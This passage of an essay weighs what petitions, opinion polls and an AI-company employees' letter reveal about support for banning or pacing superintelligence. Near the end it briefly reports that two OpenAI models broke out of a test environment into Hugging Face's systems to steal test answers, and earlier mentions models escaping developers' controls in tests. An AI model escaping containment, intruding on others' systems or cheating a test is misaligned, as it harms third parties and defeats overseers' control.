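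Signers may also disagree about when to lift the ban. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk of everyone dying must first be very low. Another signer might accept a higher risk if scientists and the public did.

On the British Parliament's site, Simon Guy Woolley's petition for a global ban on developing superintelligence had 63 signatures at one count. Another petition there, *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, closed after six months with 85, far below the threshold for a government reply. FLI's total is about 2,000 times as large as Woolley's, but FLI had famous supporters and a press office, so the gap doesn't measure a difference in public support for the idea.

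### A million signatures under several slogans

In March 2026 FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a longer list of principles about human control, children, jobs and corporate responsibility. Ekō is collecting signatures for it on several web pages. One of them, *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), says that "with one million signatures, we'll have a powerful public mandate" to deliver to legislators, regulators and technology executives. Ekō's *The Human Statement* also has a target of one million signatures and showed 340,000 at one count.

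A million people would be about 0.4% of American adults, or 0.01% of the world's population. Ekō asks for a name, an email address and a country, and accepts signatures from anywhere, so neither population is an exact basis for comparison. A mandate normally comes from a vote that opponents could also take part in.

It is also unclear what the million people would have endorsed. Ekō's *Real Life Beats Fake AI* (2026) uses a different slogan, and *Pro Human Declaration* accuses "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of infiltrating government. *Sign If You Agree*, a version on Change.org that had two signatures, begins with companies' use of personal data. "Say No To Reckless AI" asks governments and companies to protect human dignity, hold powerful AI companies accountable and invest in technology that improves people's lives. Many AI executives could sign this text, which doesn't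 mention superintelligence. Although the declaration's principles include a prohibition on superintelligence, it would be misleading to present the total as a million people calling for a ban.

Some visitors may also sign because of a doubtful claim. Ekō tells them that some of the most powerful AI systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped", without naming one. Models have escaped their developers' controls during tests, but that doesn't mean anyone designed them to.

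Ekō tests different messages. Its "Reckless AI" page has two versions, one that opens with off-switches and one that opens with laws. The links for sharing its pages contain labels such as "reckless_ai" and "human_dignity", which would let Ekō compare how many people each slogan brings in. Campaigns do this routinely, but the wording they keep is then the one that attracted the most signers, which may not be the one that best describes what those signers want.

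Advertising makes a total still harder to interpret. The web address of one copy of the page contains tracking tags for a Google video advert that name FLI, so some signers probably came from paid adverts. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a separate advertising campaign that could spend up to $8 million, starting in five American states.

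A person who signs after seeing an advert is as genuine a supporter as any other, unlike the people whose names the broadband industry's contractors copied from stolen records. But advertising makes the total depend partly on the campaign's budget. Suppose that adverts cost $20 per thousand views and two viewers in every thousand sign. Each signature costs $10, and a million cost $10 million. If the cause were half as popular and only one viewer in a thousand signed, the campaign could still collect a million signatures by spending $20 million. The share of viewers who signed would be more informative than the total, but even that share would exaggerate support, because advertising platforms try to show adverts to people who are likely to respond.

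Ekō also asks each signer to pass the statement to three people they trust. If each of the 340,000 had persuaded two more people to sign, the petition would have passed its target in a single round. Friends often share opinions, so this kind of recruitment adds people who resemble the existing signers, whereas adverts might reach people outside the movement.

Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a rival petition that the Center for AI Safety is running with popular video creators, calls for a global slowdown and advertises the support of creators with more than 300 million subscribers. Those subscribers haven't signed anything, and anyone who follows five of the creators is counted five times. The creators' reasons for signing are more useful evidence. One creator mentions AI models that hacked a company, another mentions the environment, and a third mentions misinformation. A slowdown might help with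 all three problems, but clear labels on AI-generated videos might be enough to satisfy the third creator.

In September, the Scripps News headline *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) gave a higher figure than any of these totals. FLI's 134,015 signatures and Ekō's 340,000 add up to less than half a million, even if nobody signed both. If "millions" were a projection from opinion polls, it would be far too low.

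### What the polls add

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online about the principles in its declaration. In its *New Poll* (2026), 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. Another 9% disagreed, and 22% took neither side. The wording is close to that of the Statement on Superintelligence, so the poll gives an estimate of how many people would have refused to sign, which the petition does not.

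FLI weighted the answers by traits such as age, education and 2024 vote, and by performance on attention checks, including questions about politicians who don't exist. Weighting by attention checks is a sensible precaution against careless or bogus respondents. The published margin of error is 4.7 points, about what a random sample of 435 people would have. If the respondents came from an opt-in panel, as in most online polls, the margin doesn't include any error caused by differences between people who join such panels and the rest of the public.

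Even so, those 1,004 answers are a much better guide than the 134,015 signatures to how many Americans favour a prohibition. The signatures don't improve that estimate, but they do provide a list of people willing to have their names used, some of whom may do more for the cause.

Other polls point in a similar direction, but their sponsors had different interests and asked different questions. Team Human cites one from Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, quotes a finding from Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy. Gallup ran a survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and so has little reason to exaggerate support for slowing down.

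| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Prohibit superintelligence until conditions are met | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| FLI | A package of protections, or fast and lightly regulated development | 80% to 10% |
| Data for Progress | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour |
| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% to 9% |
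| Pew | Worry that the government won't regulate AI enough, or that it will go too far | About 3 to 1 |
| Anthropic's Public Record | Choose up to three ways to make AI benefit humanity | 27% include slowing down for safety |

The Gallup and Pew results make it hard to dismiss the demand for regulation as a product of campaigners' loaded questions, especially since Gallup's question mentioned a downside of regulation. But neither organization asked about banning superintelligence, so their results can't confirm the 69%.

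FLI's 80% is the least informative result in the table because respondents had to choose between two packages. In the first, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, children have protection, privacy rights are strong and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the second, AI development moves fast, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Someone who cares only about children's safety would probably choose the first, and so would someone who wants privacy laws but no other restrictions. Neither package matched the views of voters who wanted strict rules on chatbots for children and light rules on everything else.

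The question about superintelligence is clearer, but people were asked to agree or disagree with a single statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. In a Pew experiment, 55% agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, but only 33% chose military strength when Pew offered diplomacy as the alternative. A similar 22-point drop would cut support for the prohibition from 69% to 47%, which is no longer a majority but still far above the 9% who disagreed.

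The statement also mentioned the benefit of waiting, safety, but none of the drawbacks, such as slower medical research or the chance that another country would ignore the ban. Nearly half of the people in Anthropic's survey named curing diseases among their top hopes for AI, and some of them might hesitate to support a ban if they thought it would delay cures. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, used a more obviously slanted question, which was difficult to disagree with without appearing to favour inaction. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

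Wording can also reduce support for a campaign's position. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper found that 62% of Americans thought the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% thought it should forbid them. "Prohibit" is as harsh as "forbid", so a milder version of FLI's question might have drawn even more support.

None of these percentages measures how much people care. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation has endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so it had no motive to play down the risk. The ranking is consistent with the 69% if many people would support a ban when a pollster mentions one but rarely think about superintelligence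 otherwise. In that case, few voters might notice if a politician acted on the 69%.

### Who signed the employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace" that progress.

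The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the first day's list, which contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Colleagues and journalists can easily check whether a named person works where they say they do, but readers have to trust the organisers' checks for the anonymous entries, which make up about a quarter of the list.

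These employees have seen unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does. When more than a thousand of them signed a warning that AI research may soon be automated, they gave outsiders information that a million members of the public could not have given. But their special knowledge is about the technology, and they can't infer from it whether governments could enforce an international agreement or how much delay the public would accept.

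Employees who sign may also risk a promotion or a manager's goodwill, and the 267 anonymous entries suggest that some of them thought so. The risk was probably small at companies whose leaders had signed too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Some junior staff may even have found it awkward not to sign. The request was also easy for the companies to accept, since it didn't require any of them to slow down.

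A sceptic could add that the leading labs would benefit from international rules that held back smaller competitors. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was striking and deserved attention. Their agreement makes a ploy by a single company unlikely, but the rivals share an interest in staying ahead of everyone else.

Some signers gave reasons that readers don't have to take on trust. The computer scientist Dawn Song pointed to CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Other researchers can repeat such tests. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which goes further than the letter. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment, so most signers' motives are unknown.

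News reports sometimes made the request sound stronger than it was. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but they had asked only for the means to do so if it became necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Counting all 1,324 signers as supporters of FLI's prohibition would therefore include some who would probably object.

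### What silence inside the labs means

The share of staff who signed depends on who counts as staff. At a rough guess, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams had between 10,000 and 25,000 employees in the summer of 2026. The 1,324 signers would then be between 5% and 13% of them, or slightly less because some signers worked elsewhere. If everyone at Google and Meta counts, more than 200,000 people, the share falls below 1%. The narrower group is the better comparison, because someone who sells advertising for Google has no more inside knowledge of AI research than most outsiders.

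By the formula for petitions, support among AI staff could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly everyone. An earlier letter shows how much narrower the range can be in a small population. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. At least nine in ten had signed, so the opinions of the rest hardly mattered. (Some employees later said they had felt pressure to sign, which is a different problem.)

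Not signing is slightly more informative among lab employees than among the public. People who didn't sign FLI's statement may never have heard of it, but few AI researchers can have missed a letter that their own chief scientists had signed and newspapers had covered. The list stayed open after publication and grew by only 190 names in five days. Most of the staff who still hadn't signed probably knew about the letter.

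That leaves several other possible reasons for not signing. Some employees may have thought the letter was wrong, and others that it was too weak. Some may have agreed with it but feared for their jobs or visas, or they may never sign such letters. An anonymous survey of a random sample of employees could distinguish these groups, and each company already has a complete list of employees to sample from.

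### How labs and governments responded

The labs kept developing more capable models after the Statement on Superintelligence, as they had after FLI's earlier letter, a 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Ekō's petition was still well short of the million signatures the group wants to deliver.

The response to the employees was much warmer. OpenAI issued a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world has to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the need for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

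In September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that other major developers backed the call but policymakers' reactions were mixed. Later that month world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and international coordination. Aguirre (2026), responding for FLI in *Statement*, welcomed such calls but said the situation required practical solutions.

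The statements from executives and presidents came after the petitions but may not have been a result of them. Between the two, shortly before the employees' letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. Executives could also see their own models improving. Either the incident or the improvement might have changed their minds without the petitions.

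The employees' letter is an especially poor test of whether signatures influence labs, because some of the people who responded to it had also signed it. Amodei, for example, had already signed the letter when he published his September essay, so the essay can't count as a concession to it. The letter may have made it easier for executives at rival companies to speak openly, as Schulman hoped when he described it as a way to establish common knowledge, but that effect is hard to separate from those of other events that summer.

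Competition also limits what any lab could do in response to a petition. Each lab may prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but still expect to lose customers and staff if it slows down alone. Even a lab that was certain 69% of the public wanted a prohibition could stop only its own work. That helps explain why the employees addressed their request to a government.
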